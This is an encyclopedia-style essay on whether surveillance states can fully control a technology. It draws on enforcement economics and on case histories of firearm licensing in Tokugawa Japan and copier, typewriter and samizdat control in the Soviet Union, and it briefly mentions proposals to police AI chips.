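# Can a surveillance state achieve total control of a technology? Historical cases and proposals to police AI

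## What total control would require

Technology control is a government's effort to decide who may make, own or use a technology. The methods range from licences and export rules to house searches, informers and the death penalty. Tokugawa Japan restricted firearms, the Soviet Union restricted photocopiers, and China banned bitcoin mining in 2021. More recently, researchers and officials worried about artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed policing the chips and data centres that large AI systems run on. A few writers have asked whether a government might one day have to watch everyone.

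A surveillance state, meaning one that monitors its population closely and with few legal limits, seems best able to enforce a ban on a technology, because its police can search without a warrant and its courts rarely acquit. Whether even such a state can stop a technology completely depends a good deal on what "completely" means.

### Total and sufficient control

Total control means that no prohibited use of a technology occurs anywhere the state claims authority. Sufficient control is a weaker condition in which prohibited use continues but stays below the level that would defeat the purpose of the ban. Much of the disagreement about whether bans work comes from one side arguing about total control while the other means sufficient control. For example, a critic may cite a smuggled radio as proof that a ban on radios has failed, while a defender points to the millions of households without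 one, and both can be right because they are applying different standards.

Goldsmith (1998), in *The Internet and the Abiding Significance of Territorial Sovereignty*, argued that governments could regulate the internet. Many lawyers in the 1990s believed they could not, because data crossed borders unseen and publishers could easily move abroad. Goldsmith replied that governments already regulate pollution and foreign fraud, which also slip across borders, and that "regulation need not be perfect to be effective". A government has to discourage an activity until the amount that remains is acceptable. Goldsmith left open what counts as acceptable, as he had to, because it depends on what the government wants to prevent. A government that bans guns to forestall a rebellion can accept some hidden guns, but it cannot accept any if its aim is that nobody should ever shoot an official.

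### Leakage, chokepoints and the single copy

Leakage is the share of a prohibited activity, or of a stock of equipment, that escapes control. The same amount of leakage does far more damage with some technologies than with others.

For some technologies, one escaped copy is enough to defeat total control. Texts and computer files are so easy to copy that police who seize 999 of 1,000 copies only delay their spread, since people can make more from the last one. Samizdat, the uncensored texts that readers in the Soviet bloc copied and passed on privately, spread this way. Other technologies need sustained activity at scale. A factory needs workers, raw materials and power every day, as does a data centre that trains AI models, so smuggling out one machine does not give someone a working factory. After the first failure of control, leakage of copyable things therefore tends to grow by itself,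 while leakage of large installations stays roughly the same unless someone keeps adding to it.

Even for a text, whether a ban succeeds depends on its purpose. A censor may keep most people from reading a text for decades even if some copies survive, though a single surviving copy defeats a ban meant to eliminate the text entirely.

Large installations also tend to depend on chokepoints, which are stages of supply with so few producers or sites that controlling them limits everyone downstream. Goldsmith's account of internet regulation rests largely on chokepoints, although he does not use the word. A government that cannot reach a foreign publisher can still act against local users, the local companies that carry the data and the local hardware that receives it. He cites a 1997 press report that every local internet server in China had to send its foreign traffic through nodes under one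 ministry. *The Move to the Middle* (Palfrey and Rogoyski, 2006) describes the same approach, in which states force network intermediaries to serve state interests. Hardware supply can be even more concentrated. According to *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025), Nvidia supplied about 92 percent of the specialised processors that developers use to train large language models.

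How controllable a technology is depends partly on its design. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) compares the sale of pornography in shops and online. Laws against selling it to children mostly work in shops, largely because a child cannot easily pass for an adult across a counter. On the internet of the 1990s, sellers could not see a customer's age, so the same laws worked far less well. Engineers had built the internet without a way to identify users, but Lessig argued that governments could make it more controllable by pressing them to add one.

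Controls at a chokepoint are blunt, though. When German prosecutors threatened the online service CompuServe over discussion groups that broke German law, the company could not block the groups in Germany alone, so it blocked them for customers in other countries too. Chokepoint controls also restrict only new supply, not the equipment people already own or what they have already learned.

### The arithmetic of catching everyone

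Suppose that 1,000 people break a ban independently of one another, and that the police catch each of them with probability 0.99. Few real police forces come anywhere near that rate. The chance that they catch all 1,000 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or 0.99^1000, which is about 0.004 percent. Better policing helps less than one might expect:

| Chance of catching each violator | Expected number who escape | Chance that nobody escapes |
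|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

To have a 50 percent chance of catching all 1,000 violators, the police must catch each one with a probability of about 99.93 percent. For 10,000 violators, the required probability is about 99.993 percent.

Repetition can also work for the state. Suppose a hidden factory has to stay in one place, and inspectors visit it 60 times with only a 5 percent chance of noticing it on each visit. The factory survives all 60 visits with probability 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974) gives the general formula. Someone who commits n offenses, each with a probability p of detection, faces a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^n of at least one conviction, which approaches certainty as n grows. Even mediocre inspectors will therefore probably find a stationary target if they have enough time.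 But if they visit monthly, the factory has a 54 percent chance of lasting its first year, so a project that needs only a year may be finished before anyone finds it.

Both calculations assume that each detection is independent of the others, but a single cause can make all 60 visits fail. If there is a 10 percent chance that somebody has bribed the inspectors, or that the site is missing from their list, the factory's chance of survival rises from 4.6 percent to about 14 percent, and no number of further visits by the same inspectors will bring it below 10 percent. Stigler describes an effect in the other direction. He says p rises after each arrest because the police learn an offender's habits, which gives professional criminals a reason to attempt fewer but larger crimes.

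If the cases of the 1,000 violators are linked, the police can have a much better chance of catching them all, even though the expected number of escapes is still 10. If all 1,000 belong to one network whose members are either all caught or all missed, the police have a 99 percent chance of catching everyone and a 1 percent chance of catching no one. Real violators fall somewhere between full independence and a single network. They also differ in skill, and 0.99 is only an average. The ten who escape are probably among the most careful, which makes them good teachers for later violators.

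### False alarms

The police have to find violators and tell them apart from everyone else. How well they can do this depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all people who are violators.

Suppose that 1,000 violators live in a country of 10 million people. The police have a test, perhaps a program that reads phone records, which flags 99 percent of violators and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. If they run it on the whole population, it flags 990 violators and misses 10. It also flags 99,990 innocent people, 1 percent of the other 9,999,000. Of the 100,980 people flagged, fewer than one in a hundred is a violator. If each name takes a week to check, one investigator would need roughly 2,000 years to get through the list.

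A second test of the same quality, with errors unrelated to those of the first, cuts the list to about 980 violators and 1,000 innocent people, which a police force can handle. But about 20 violators escape instead of 10, because each test misses some. A state that aims at sufficient control would accept this exchange, but one that aims at total control cannot.

A ruthless government might skip the second test and punish all 100,980. Stigler concedes that an agency could easily catch most of the guilty if nobody limited how many innocent people it charged and convicted. He objects that convicting the innocent weakens deterrence, since obeying no longer keeps people safe. With the numbers above, that objection is not very strong, because an innocent person runs a 1 percent risk of punishment and a violator a 99 percent risk, so obeying is still safer. The government would have bigger problems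 in providing prisons for 100,000 people, losing their work and facing their families' resentment, and it would still miss 10 violators.

### The rising cost of the last violation

Economists have a standard explanation of why governments leave some crimes unpunished. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, asks how many offenses a society should permit. He adds up what crime costs in a single expression:

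L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

Here O is the number of offenses and D is the net damage they do. C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, which rises with the probability of conviction p. The last term is the cost of punishment, where f is the punishment as the offender feels it and b converts that into a cost to society. For a fine, b is about zero, because the money changes hands. For prison, b is more than one, because taxpayers also pay for guards and buildings. The best policy minimises L and generally leaves some offenses undetected, because past some point another arrest costs more than it saves. Becker grants that a government interested only in deterrence could push p close to 1.

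Becker's model cannot be used to prove that complete enforcement is never worthwhile, because he assumes that the marginal cost of detection does not fall as the probability of detection rises. He adds this and similar conditions partly so that the best policy will not lie at an extreme. The assumption is plausible, since the police presumably catch careless offenders first and must spend more hours on each careful one. Stigler, who makes the same argument from cost, observes that tenacious pursuit succeeded in famous cases such as the English train robbery, and infers that few crimes by sane people could escape detection if the state paid enough. He expects governments to approach such spending only for crimes of enormous importance. A ruler who thinks a technology threatens his survival might well consider its use that important.

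Harsher punishment is cheaper than detection, and Becker notes that governments have often relied on it instead. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, English-speaking countries punished severely but caught rather few offenders. However, the studies of American felonies that Becker cites generally found that offenders responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. A state that cut its police until the chance of conviction halved, and doubled sentences to keep the expected penalty the same, would therefore probably deter fewer people. Stigler adds that severe penalties for minor offences weaken the deterrent to worse ones. If a thief loses his hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take 5,000. Similarly, someone who already faces execution for owning a forbidden device loses little by lending it to the neighbours.

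### The enforcer problem

The officials who enforce a ban have interests of their own, and they may take bribes, ignore violations or misreport what they find. This enforcer problem deserves more weight than most discussions of surveillance give it, because even with better cameras, someone still has to act on the recordings.

Bribery is the plainest form of corruption. A violator who faces a fine of 10,000 gains by paying an inspector 4,000 to ignore the violation. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement*, show that such bribes weaken deterrence, and that the state may be unable to make up the loss by raising the penalty, because a higher penalty also increases what a violator will pay to avoid it. They find that spending money to catch corrupt officials may be worthwhile even where it does not stop the corruption, since the risk of a second punishment adds to the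 violator's expected penalty. But the officials who investigate corrupt inspectors can also be bribed.

An enforcer paid for each violation he finds earns most when violations are common and nothing if he deters everyone. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a theoretical paper on such enforcers, concludes that very intense monitoring may be unattainable for this reason. Fixed salaries avoid the problem but give officials less reason to search hard for violations. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes another problem, which it calls the "punisher's dilemma", a term from earlier work. Agents want more pay for carrying out harsher threats, and at some level the threat stops being credible because the ruler cannot afford it.

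Misreporting is harder to see. Stigler cites the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which reported inspecting 12,625 plants for the labelling of furs and textiles and settling 213 cases in fiscal 1966. Such counts of an agency's activity don't show how many violations it missed, and an agency with a budget to defend has little reason to find out.

### What rulers can know

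In a 1998 book, the economist Ronald Wintrobe described what he called the dictator's dilemma: the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so he lacks the information he needs to keep power. Gehlbach and colleagues open with the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu, who addressed a crowd in Bucharest in late 1989, apparently expecting support. The crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days.

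Their paper models this idea. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and he sees only a public signal, such as whether a crowd cheers. The crowd always cheers a popular ruler, and it cheers an unpopular one with probability q, which rises with the repressiveness of the regime. If p now stands for the ruler's initial belief that he is popular, his belief after hearing cheers is p / (p + (1 − p)q). For a ruler who starts at 30 percent, cheering in a mild regime, with q at 0.1, raises his belief to 81 percent. In a harsh regime, with q at 0.9, it rises only to 32 percent, so he learns almost nothing from the cheering.

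Wintrobe and Gehlbach's group write about popularity, but their reasoning also applies to bans on technology. When a province reports no violations, its people may be obeying, or they may be hiding what they do from officials who would rather not find it. The harsher the penalties, the less a ruler can learn from such a report. Gehlbach and colleagues also show that the dilemma matters less under severe repression. Repression makes the security forces easier to mobilise, and a very repressive ruler sends them out every time without knowing whether he needs to. Under a ban, this would mean searching everyone regardless of the reports, which would again produce the 100,000 false alarms.

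More fundamentally, total control would require knowledge that never reaches the capital, such as the existence of workshops missing from official registers. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against central economic planning because much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place" and is scattered among the people there. Frey applies this to the Soviet Union, where, in his reading, the planners' main difficulty was gathering local knowledge, not processing data. The political scientist James C. Scott made a related argument in his 1998 book *Seeing Like a State*, writing that governments make societies "legible" through surnames, land maps and standard measures, but that these simplifications leave out the informal practices people use to get things done.

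Hayek's and Scott's arguments are somewhat weaker against prohibition than against planning. A planner has to know what every factory should make, while a policeman enforcing a ban only has to know whether the forbidden activity goes on in each place. That may be fairly easy to learn about a large installation that draws a great deal of power, but for a file on a private computer it is about as hard as Hayek and Scott suggest.

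### The state's own need for the technology

Rulers usually want to keep a useful technology for their armies and industries while denying it to others, so they must keep trained people, spare parts and working equipment within the country, and some of these can end up in other hands. Tight control may also reduce the technology's benefits. Frey contrasts Silicon Valley, where engineers moved between competing start-ups, with Zelenograd, the Soviet imitation on the edge of Moscow, where government officials directed everything. The Soviet Union never made good use of computing, but its economy had many other problems, so the comparison cannot show how much of the failure came from control. Frey argues more broadly that centralised states are good at copying known technology but bad at inventing what comes next. This suggests that control sacrifices the most benefit when a technology is still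 changing fast.

A government that needs a technology can still require a version of it that is easier to police. Lessig (1998) makes this argument in *The Laws of Cyberspace*, in response to some writers in the 1990s who thought that nations cannot live without the internet and, once they have it, cannot control it. He attributes this idea, the "techno-gotcha", to the legal scholar James Boyle, and rejects the second half of it. As an example, he points to a 1997 FBI proposal that makers of encryption software build in a way for investigators to read messages. Dependence on a technology makes a complete ban difficult, but it leaves room for a good deal of control.

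### Whether a ruler needs completeness

The obstacles above all concern total control, and a ruler can reply that he never wanted it. He may only want to prevent an uprising or a rival army, or to keep people using a currency, and ten violators out of a thousand do not threaten any of these goals. Goldsmith quotes Lessig's argument that a rule which makes an activity more burdensome will reduce it, often substantially, and that this justifies the rule even if some of the activity continues. On this view, what matters is that the police catch 99 percent of violators and that the expectation of being caught deters other people from trying, so the 0.004 percent chance of catching everyone is irrelevant.

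This reply is right for most technologies that states have tried to ban, because the harm grows with the amount of use. If 1 percent of the activity survives, so does roughly 1 percent of the harm. The reply is wrong when a single use does all the harm the ban was meant to prevent. Sufficient control then means total control, and the state again needs 99.93 percent for even odds. Much of the argument over AI is about which kind of technology it is.

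The ruler also has to know that leakage is below the level he can tolerate. His evidence comes from inspectors who may be taking bribes and subjects who are afraid to talk, so leakage can exceed that level without his noticing. Cheaper monitoring might ease this problem. Lessig warned in 1998 that people in free countries owed much of their liberty to the high cost of monitoring them, and that this cost was about to fall.

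## Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Writers who believe that a society can give up an advanced weapon usually cite Japan under the Tokugawa family, who ruled as shoguns, or military rulers, from 1603 to 1868. Beneath them, more than 200 regional lords, the daimyo, governed their own domains. Historians who read the village registers found something rather different from the popular account, in which the shoguns took over a country that made guns by the thousand and returned it to using swords.

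### Guns in the civil wars

In 1543 Portuguese traders sheltering from a storm on Tanegashima, an island in southern Japan, showed its lord their matchlock muskets, which fire when a smouldering cord touches the powder. He bought two and told a swordsmith to copy them, according to a short history by MLIT, Japan's transport and tourism ministry. Some historians think pirates and traders had already brought guns from Southeast Asia. Either way, smiths in several places were making matchlocks by 1545.

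Japan was then in the middle of a long civil war, and its armies adopted guns quickly. The Date family sent 100 gunners, 100 spearmen and 50 archers to the invasion of Korea in 1592. Eight years later, in the campaign that gave Tokugawa Ieyasu control of the country, the family fielded 1,200 gunners, 850 spearmen and 200 archers.

In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who unified Japan before the Tokugawa, ordered peasants to hand over their weapons, and many accounts date Japanese gun control from this "sword hunt". *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018), a review of the Japanese research, points out that the order's first article listed firearms but the second mentioned only long and short swords. Officials mostly collected blades. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García 2026) cites a list from Kaga Province with 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no guns. Another list, from a district near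 Osaka, has 26 guns against 2,980 swords of both kinds. Enomoto concludes that Hideyoshi mainly wanted to stop peasants from carrying swords, which marked a man as a warrior, and that he made little effort to take their guns.

### Licensed gunsmiths

The Tokugawa did more to control production. In 1607 they made Nagahama, a gunmaking district near Kyoto, the only place authorised to make guns and powder. Gunsmiths there could not travel to other provinces or share their methods, and they had to report to the government in Edo (now Tokyo) before selling a gun. A firearms magistrate supervised them. By about 1625 four master families and forty ordinary ones worked under this system, and the government paid them a stipend whether or not they made anything. The stipend addressed a weakness of any production chokepoint, since idle producers look for other customers.

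Nagahama's monopoly was never complete, because the port of Sakai also kept making guns for buyers the government approved. Sakai's smiths made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and 3,883 in 1653. By around 1700 output had collapsed, though figures for that period disagree, ranging from about 500 guns to fewer than 50. Some smiths went into debt waiting for the government to pay for its orders, and by 1715 only about 20 remained, down from 82 at the peak. But the trade survived. Yabuta (2023) notes in *堺の刃物鍛冶と鉄炮鍛冶* that the Inoue Sekiemon family's workshop appears on an official map of Sakai from 1689. Researchers have found more than 20,000 documents belonging to the family.

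### Perrin's thesis

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the case famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to the summary in Kirkus Reviews (1979), the Japanese had surpassed European weaponry by the late sixteenth century, then turned away from guns after 1637 and did without them for over 200 years, until American warships arrived. An essay in the Nippon Foundation's library lists Perrin's reasons for the change: the Japanese wanted to restore a code of ethics that guns had damaged, foreigners already thought the country too strong to invade, and many Japanese despised a Western culture that they associated with guns, Christianity and commerce.

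Perrin, who had served in the Korean War, offered Japan's experience as encouragement to people trying to control nuclear weapons. He also thought it showed that an economy without growth could support a prosperous and civilised life. In *a giant step back*, the historian Watt (1979) enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved this claim about growth.

According to Enomoto, Japanese specialists found that Perrin had ignored the archives and that neither warriors nor peasants had given up their guns. His book still shaped the English-language debate for decades, although the disarmament it described had not happened. Supporters of gun control cited that disarmament as a success, while the American gun-rights advocate David Kopel cited it as proof that disarmament needs a dictatorship.

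### The guns in the villages

David Howell, a historian of Japan, showed in a 2009 article that guns were surprisingly common in the villages around Edo. Building on work by Tsukamoto Manabu, he argued that for most of the period people regarded them as farm tools for killing or scaring off the animals that ate the crops.

In the northern domain of Hachinohe, cold weather and wild boar ruined the harvest of 1749, and the registered population fell from 71,852 to 52,890 in seven months, according to Murakami's *猟師鉄砲の地域格差*, a study of hunters' guns in northern Japan. The domain later lent guns to hunters. Its hunters, farmers and low-ranking soldiers killed some 13,000 boar and deer over the next half century.

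In 1687 the shogun Tsunayoshi ordered every domain to count its village guns and sort them into three licensed kinds. Hunters could fire live rounds, other farmers could fire only blanks to scare animals, and a few people could keep a gun for self-defence. Historians disagree about his purpose. In *加賀藩領における鉄砲改めと狩猟・鳥獣害*, a study of the Kaga domain, Andō (2023) explains that Tsukamoto thought the order partly disarmed the population, while Nesaki Mitsuo saw it purely as one of Tsunayoshi's laws against cruelty to animals. If Nesaki is right, the most thorough gun census of the period had little to do with arms control.

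The surviving counts differ enormously from one domain to the next:

| Domain | Date | Guns in villages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto (main districts) | 1641 | 2,173 | Enomoto |
| Matsumoto | 1687 | more than 1,000 | Enomoto |
| Morioka | 1697 | 478 hunters' licences | Murakami |
| Hirosaki | 1688–1736 | 5 hunters with guns | Murakami |
| Kaga | 1755 | 120 | Andō |
| Sendai | 1756 | 3,802 | Murakami |

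In Matsumoto, villagers had at least five times as many guns as the domain's warriors, who had 200. An earlier count for Sendai gives 3,813 guns in 1689. Murakami could not trace the original, but the count is close to the later figure. He doubts that the size of the domains can explain the gap between Sendai and its neighbours, and attributes it to different policies. One estimate for the whole country is 150,000 to 200,000 guns. It is based on the number of samurai, so Howell thought the true figure could be far higher.

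### How well the licences worked

Kaga, the richest domain, was about as strict as any. After the order of 1687 its officials allowed 109 village guns and apparently confiscated the rest. When boar and deer multiplied in the 1740s, the domain sent soldiers to shoot them, but the animals hid in the undergrowth and farmers had to keep watch day and night. Local officials then searched the old registers and found that two of the permitted guns had burned and four had never reached the village they were meant for. In 1750 they issued four guns in place of some of these, without raising the total.

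The limit did not last. By 1804–05 two parts of the domain alone reported 356 guns, three times the figure for the whole domain fifty years earlier. According to Andō, villagers sold guns without reporting the sales, and the registers no longer matched the actual owners. The domain began a new registration in 1835.

Sendai was laxer. Each licensed hunter signed a pledge not to lend his gun even to his father or brother, but breaking it brought only a few days' confinement, and Murakami thinks the yearly inspections were largely a formality. One hunter, told to hand in his gun for checking, wrote to the village headman that he had pawned it the previous winter. In a clear example of the enforcer problem, he asked the headman to settle the matter quietly, since discovery would hurt the headman's position too.

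In the late 1830s, inspectors found hidden guns in 498 villages around Edo. They promised not to punish owners who registered their guns, which probably uncovered more of them than threats would have. Even local officials missed some guns. In the village of Sanbagawa, they counted 94 while preparing for the inspection, then found six more when they counted again.

### Guns that people did not fire at each other

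The Tokugawa were much more successful at controlling what people did with guns. According to Samurai Archives, an online encyclopedia that summarises Howell's article, there are many accounts of fist fights and sword deaths in street brawls, but no record of anyone shooting another person in one. Protesters took guns to demonstrations against their lords, but they fired them as signals. The major exception was the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38, when both sides shot to kill. One lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels of his domain, but even then his successor returned them in 1639.

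Enomoto attributes this restraint partly to fear. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to destroy any village that used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water. She also describes a tacit bargain in which lords and protesters did not shoot at each other. Villages did much of the daily supervision, and one refused to renew a man's permission because his neighbours considered him selfish. The restraint is fairly well documented, but its cause is less certain, because fear of a massacre would produce much the same pattern as a bargain.

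In the nineteenth century, as landless men formed armed gangs, villagers and officials began to treat guns as weapons again. Howell dates this change to the 1840s. By the 1860s villages were forming armed patrols, often with official encouragement.

The shoguns never had total control of firearms, and they did not try for it. They wanted to prevent any lord or peasant league from making war on them, and for more than two centuries their control was enough to do that. Production of new military firearms fell to very little and designs barely changed, but possession remained widespread.

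### Why military gunmaking declined

Of the explanations for the decline in gun production, the small number of gunsmiths is the most relevant to later attempts at control, but it only partly fits the dates. Sakai's output peaked almost fifty years after the order of 1607, so concentrating production did not by itself reduce it. The sharpest falls came in the early 1670s and around 1700, after new licensing rules, which suggests that restricting buyers mattered more than restricting makers. Production also became less concentrated over time. A good blacksmith could make or repair a matchlock, and in the eighteenth century local smiths took over the rural market while the old centres still needed permission for private orders. Nagahama's smiths did not get that permission until 1731, and Sakai's not until 1746. Advanced computer chips differ in this respect, because very few factories can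 make them.

Peace probably explains more. After 1638 no Japanese army fought a serious war for over two centuries, and the guns left from the civil wars lasted for generations. The ministry's text *Guns as Status Symbols* attributes the fall in demand for weapons to this peace. But the government did much to keep the peace. It held the lords' wives and heirs in Edo, made the lords spend heavily on travelling there, and posted guards on the roads to stop guns from entering the city. Farmers also still wanted more guns than the licensing system allowed, so they bought hidden ones.

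Limits on foreign contact mattered more because they kept out rivals than because they kept out knowledge. The Japanese had known of the flintlock, which needs no burning cord, since 1643, and a Dutch captain presented one to the shogun in 1721. Nobody adopted it for war because nobody had an enemy who used it. The essayist lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes a political explanation of the decline that makes a similar point about domestic rivals: once the lords could not get guns, the government did not need to make them for itself.

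Perrin's idea that the samurai disdained guns is the weakest of these explanations. Eight schools of marksmanship produced 72 scrolls on marksmanship between 1608 and 1621, and from 1620 the shogun opened each year with a ritual salvo. *Displaying authority* (Lauro, 2012) traces how firearms moved from the battlefield into political ceremonies like this one. The samurai's interest in gun control lay in keeping military guns to themselves.

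### The bill in 1853

A country can safely stop improving a weapon only while no rival with better versions can reach it. Some Japanese saw the danger early. In 1842, the year Britain defeated China in the first Opium War, the scholar Sakuma Shōzan reported that Edo's coastal defences were poor. When American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports, the government had no fleet or coastal artillery able to drive them off.

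Japan could modernise its small arms more easily than its cannon. Lecture notes by Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, describe an 1855 plan to make 10,000 Western-style muskets at an armoury in Edo. Contractors had made 8,000 by 1861. By then, though, Western armies were replacing such muskets with rifles, whose grooved barrels spin the bullet and make it fly straighter. In a Western trial that Hoya cites, 20 men firing 200 shots at a large target 400 yards away hit it 9 times with muskets and 105 times with rifles. Japan had to import the newest rifles, which loaded at the breech, and could not match the heaviest Western cannon, which required large wrought-iron forgings or cast steel.

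Gun control explains only part of this gap. The rifles that made the muskets obsolete had spread through Western armies only around the middle of the century, so even if Japan had kept up with Europe until 1840, it would still have had to replace its guns. The steel, steamships and machine-equipped factories came from an industrial revolution that Japan had missed for many reasons besides gun control. China, which had never given up firearms and had fought many wars with them, did no better against Britain. Still, two centuries without competition had left Japan with gunsmiths who had little practice in improving their designs and armies that had not drilled for modern war. The government had also restricted ocean-going ships since the early seventeenth century, which probably hurt it more in 1853 than any of its controls on gunsmiths.

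The controls also made rearmament politically dangerous. The shogun needed well-armed domains to defend the coast, but he had stayed in power by keeping them weak. He let them rearm, and the domain of Satsuma bought about 6,600 foreign guns through the port of Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868. In the civil war that began in 1868, Satsuma and its ally Chōshū overthrew the shogunate.

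## Typewriters, photocopiers and samizdat in the Soviet Union

Unlike a matchlock hidden from the shogun's inspectors, a hidden text can be copied by anyone with a typewriter, so the Soviet government tried to control the machines and paper used for copying as well as what people wrote. Within days of taking power in 1917, the Bolsheviks had already issued a decree that called the opposition press as dangerous as bombs and machine guns.

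### Censors and First Departments

Glavlit, the censorship office founded in 1922, worked from lists of information that nobody could publish. It revised them roughly every year, and by 1987 the list was 183 pages long. *The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023), a study of everyday Soviet secrecy, notes that the lists were themselves secret, so cautious people assumed that more was forbidden than really was. This made the ban stricter in practice without extra policing.

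The enforcer problem includes frightened officials who enforce too much, as well as officials who look away. A 1926 report found that regional libraries had mistakenly removed books by Marx, Engels and Lenin. In the 1930s, semi-literate censors removed books that were not on any list, perhaps to please their superiors. The government blamed Glavlit's managers for the chaos and shot the agency's chief, Sergei Ingulov, for sedition.

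Inside workplaces, secret departments, later called First Departments, supervised copying. They also stored secret documents and logged their movements. A 1948 manual required every enterprise to have such a department, which reported to the director but dealt directly with the security ministry, the forerunner of the KGB. According to Lezina's *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy*, even bakeries, dairies and sewing factories had them. In defence plants, the deputy director who oversaw them was usually a KGB officer under civilian cover. The manual grew from 27 pages in 1929 to 222 in 1987.

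The First Departments focused on paper. Typists worked on secret documents in a separate room, and at the end of the day they had to hand in spoiled pages and even the sheets that protected the typewriter's roller. When photocopiers began to appear in ordinary offices in the late 1970s, anyone who wanted to use one had to fill in forms to show that the document contained no secrets. *The Copy Machine Was Invented by the Russians*, a popular history, describes Western copiers kept in guarded rooms, with a logbook entry for every copy.

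Officials worried particularly about national holidays, when someone might slip into an empty office and copy anti-Soviet material. Before each holiday, the First Department covered the copier and attached a seal that would break if a sheet came out of the machine. When desktop computers arrived in the 1980s, the departments sealed the copiers and printers but ignored the computers, because a computer did not use or produce paper.

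Sealing worked fairly well for photocopiers because there were few of them and nearly all were in state offices, but typewriters were small and cheap enough to keep at home.

### Who could own a typewriter

Popular accounts of the typewriter rules contradict each other. In *1962 Moskva 6 Serial # 89894*, a collector's note on a Soviet portable, Wright (2019) writes that, as he understands it, owners had to register every typewriter with the local police. On *Soviet Communism*, a page on a popular history website, an anonymous Russian reader denies this and thinks officials secretly took type samples after the sale.

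Better evidence suggests that the rules were strict for duplicating machines and much looser for private typewriters. The Russian national guard's list of things that needed a police permit during the Second World War includes printing works, duplicating machines, official stamps, weapons and explosives, but not typewriters (Rosgvardiya, 2019). Surviving sales papers are consistent with this. *1956 Moskva 4 Serial # 6553* (Shipilov, 2026) describes a portable that a Moscow department store sold a week after it was made, with instructions, a receipt and a factory sheet of type samples. *1951 Moskva 2 Serial # 32771* (Efremov, 2025) describes a similar sheet that names the buyer, which Efremov calls highly unusual. Names would presumably be common on such papers if buyers had needed to register.

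The type sheet may have mattered more than a register of owners. Letters on different machines vary slightly in shape and alignment, so an investigator with a sample can often match a page to its typewriter. Mikoyan wrote in *Western Winds Behind Kremlin Walls* that he knew of only one typewriter the KGB could not trace, a machine in his own home that an East German factory had given to his father, the Soviet statesman Anastas Mikoyan. His remark implies that the KGB could trace ordinary machines, or at least that well-connected people in Moscow believed it could. Most likely, private citizens could buy a typewriter without a permit, offices had to guard theirs, and the KGB held type samples from many private and office machines.

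Romania did require private owners to register their typewriters. Under a decree of March 1983, they had to get a permit from the police and bring in a sample of the machine's type, which they had to renew every year. The police could refuse a permit to anyone who had a criminal record or whom they considered a danger to the state. Renewing the samples accounted for wear on the letters, which makes samples taken at the factory less accurate over time. Romania produced much less samizdat than the Soviet Union or Poland, but it had also produced little before 1983, so the decree can explain only part of the difference.

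### Fridkin's copying machine

In the early 1950s a young Moscow physicist, Vladimir Fridkin, built what was probably the first Soviet photocopier. A minister came to see it, and the government set up a factory in Moldavia and a research institute in Lithuania to develop the idea. Fridkin took his own machine to the Institute of Crystallography, where colleagues used it to copy articles from foreign journals that they could otherwise read only at a weekly display.

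He told the rest of the story to Lang (2015), in *Oral-History:Vladimir Fridkin*. A woman from the institute's secrecy office told him to give up the machine because somebody might use it to copy forbidden literature while he was out. He thought of asking the institute's director to defend it, but decided the director was too busy. The machine went to the scrap heap, and women at the institute hung its selenium plate in their restroom as a mirror.

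Later accounts describe more direct state involvement. Aftergood's (2015) review of *The Red Web*, a book by the journalists Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan, reports that the government ordered the destruction. *Putin Can't Stop the Internet* calls the visitor a KGB officer, though this may be the same woman described differently, since the secrecy offices worked so closely with the KGB.

The date of her visit is less certain. *Putin Can't Stop the Internet* puts it in 1957, but Fridkin recalled that manuscripts by the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn were circulating at the time, and they hardly circulated before the 1960s. He may have been describing a later visit or combining memories of two periods.

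According to Fridkin, the Soviet factory and institute produced no results, and in the 1960s the government bought Western copiers for its own important offices, including the KGB's. The government wanted to use the technology while keeping it from dissidents, so it made scientists wait.

### How samizdat spread

People who wanted to circulate uncensored writing could not get access to photocopiers, so they used typewriters. *The Material Existence of Soviet Samizdat* (Komaromi, 2004) describes how typists usually stacked sheets of thin paper with carbon paper between them, so that each keystroke marked every sheet. The dissident songwriter Aleksandr Galich sang that an Erika, a German portable, "makes four copies". The thin paper was easy to hide, but the type was often blurred or pale. The copies went to trusted friends, who passed them on or typed more.

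Some people photographed foreign editions instead. They could make any number of copies, but they needed a camera and photographic paper, and the prints were bulky.

Retyping took so much work that it changed the texts. Typists made new mistakes and copied old ones. Natalya Trauberg, who translated the English writer G. K. Chesterton for samizdat, left out passages she found redundant. In an interview with Kristen Alfaro, Komaromi said that some typed versions of *Exodus*, Leon Uris's long novel about the founding of Israel, were a fraction of the original length. Its Jewish readers seem to have been glad to have it in any form.

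The spread of a text depended on how often readers retyped it. Suppose that each typing produces four copies and leads, on average, to 0.9 further typings. The text then dies out after about ten typings and 40 copies. If each typing leads to 1.5 more, ten further rounds bring the total to about 680 copies, and the number keeps growing. The police could therefore stop a text from spreading without finding every copy, by frightening enough readers out of retyping it. However, a copy left in a drawer could start the process again when people were less afraid.

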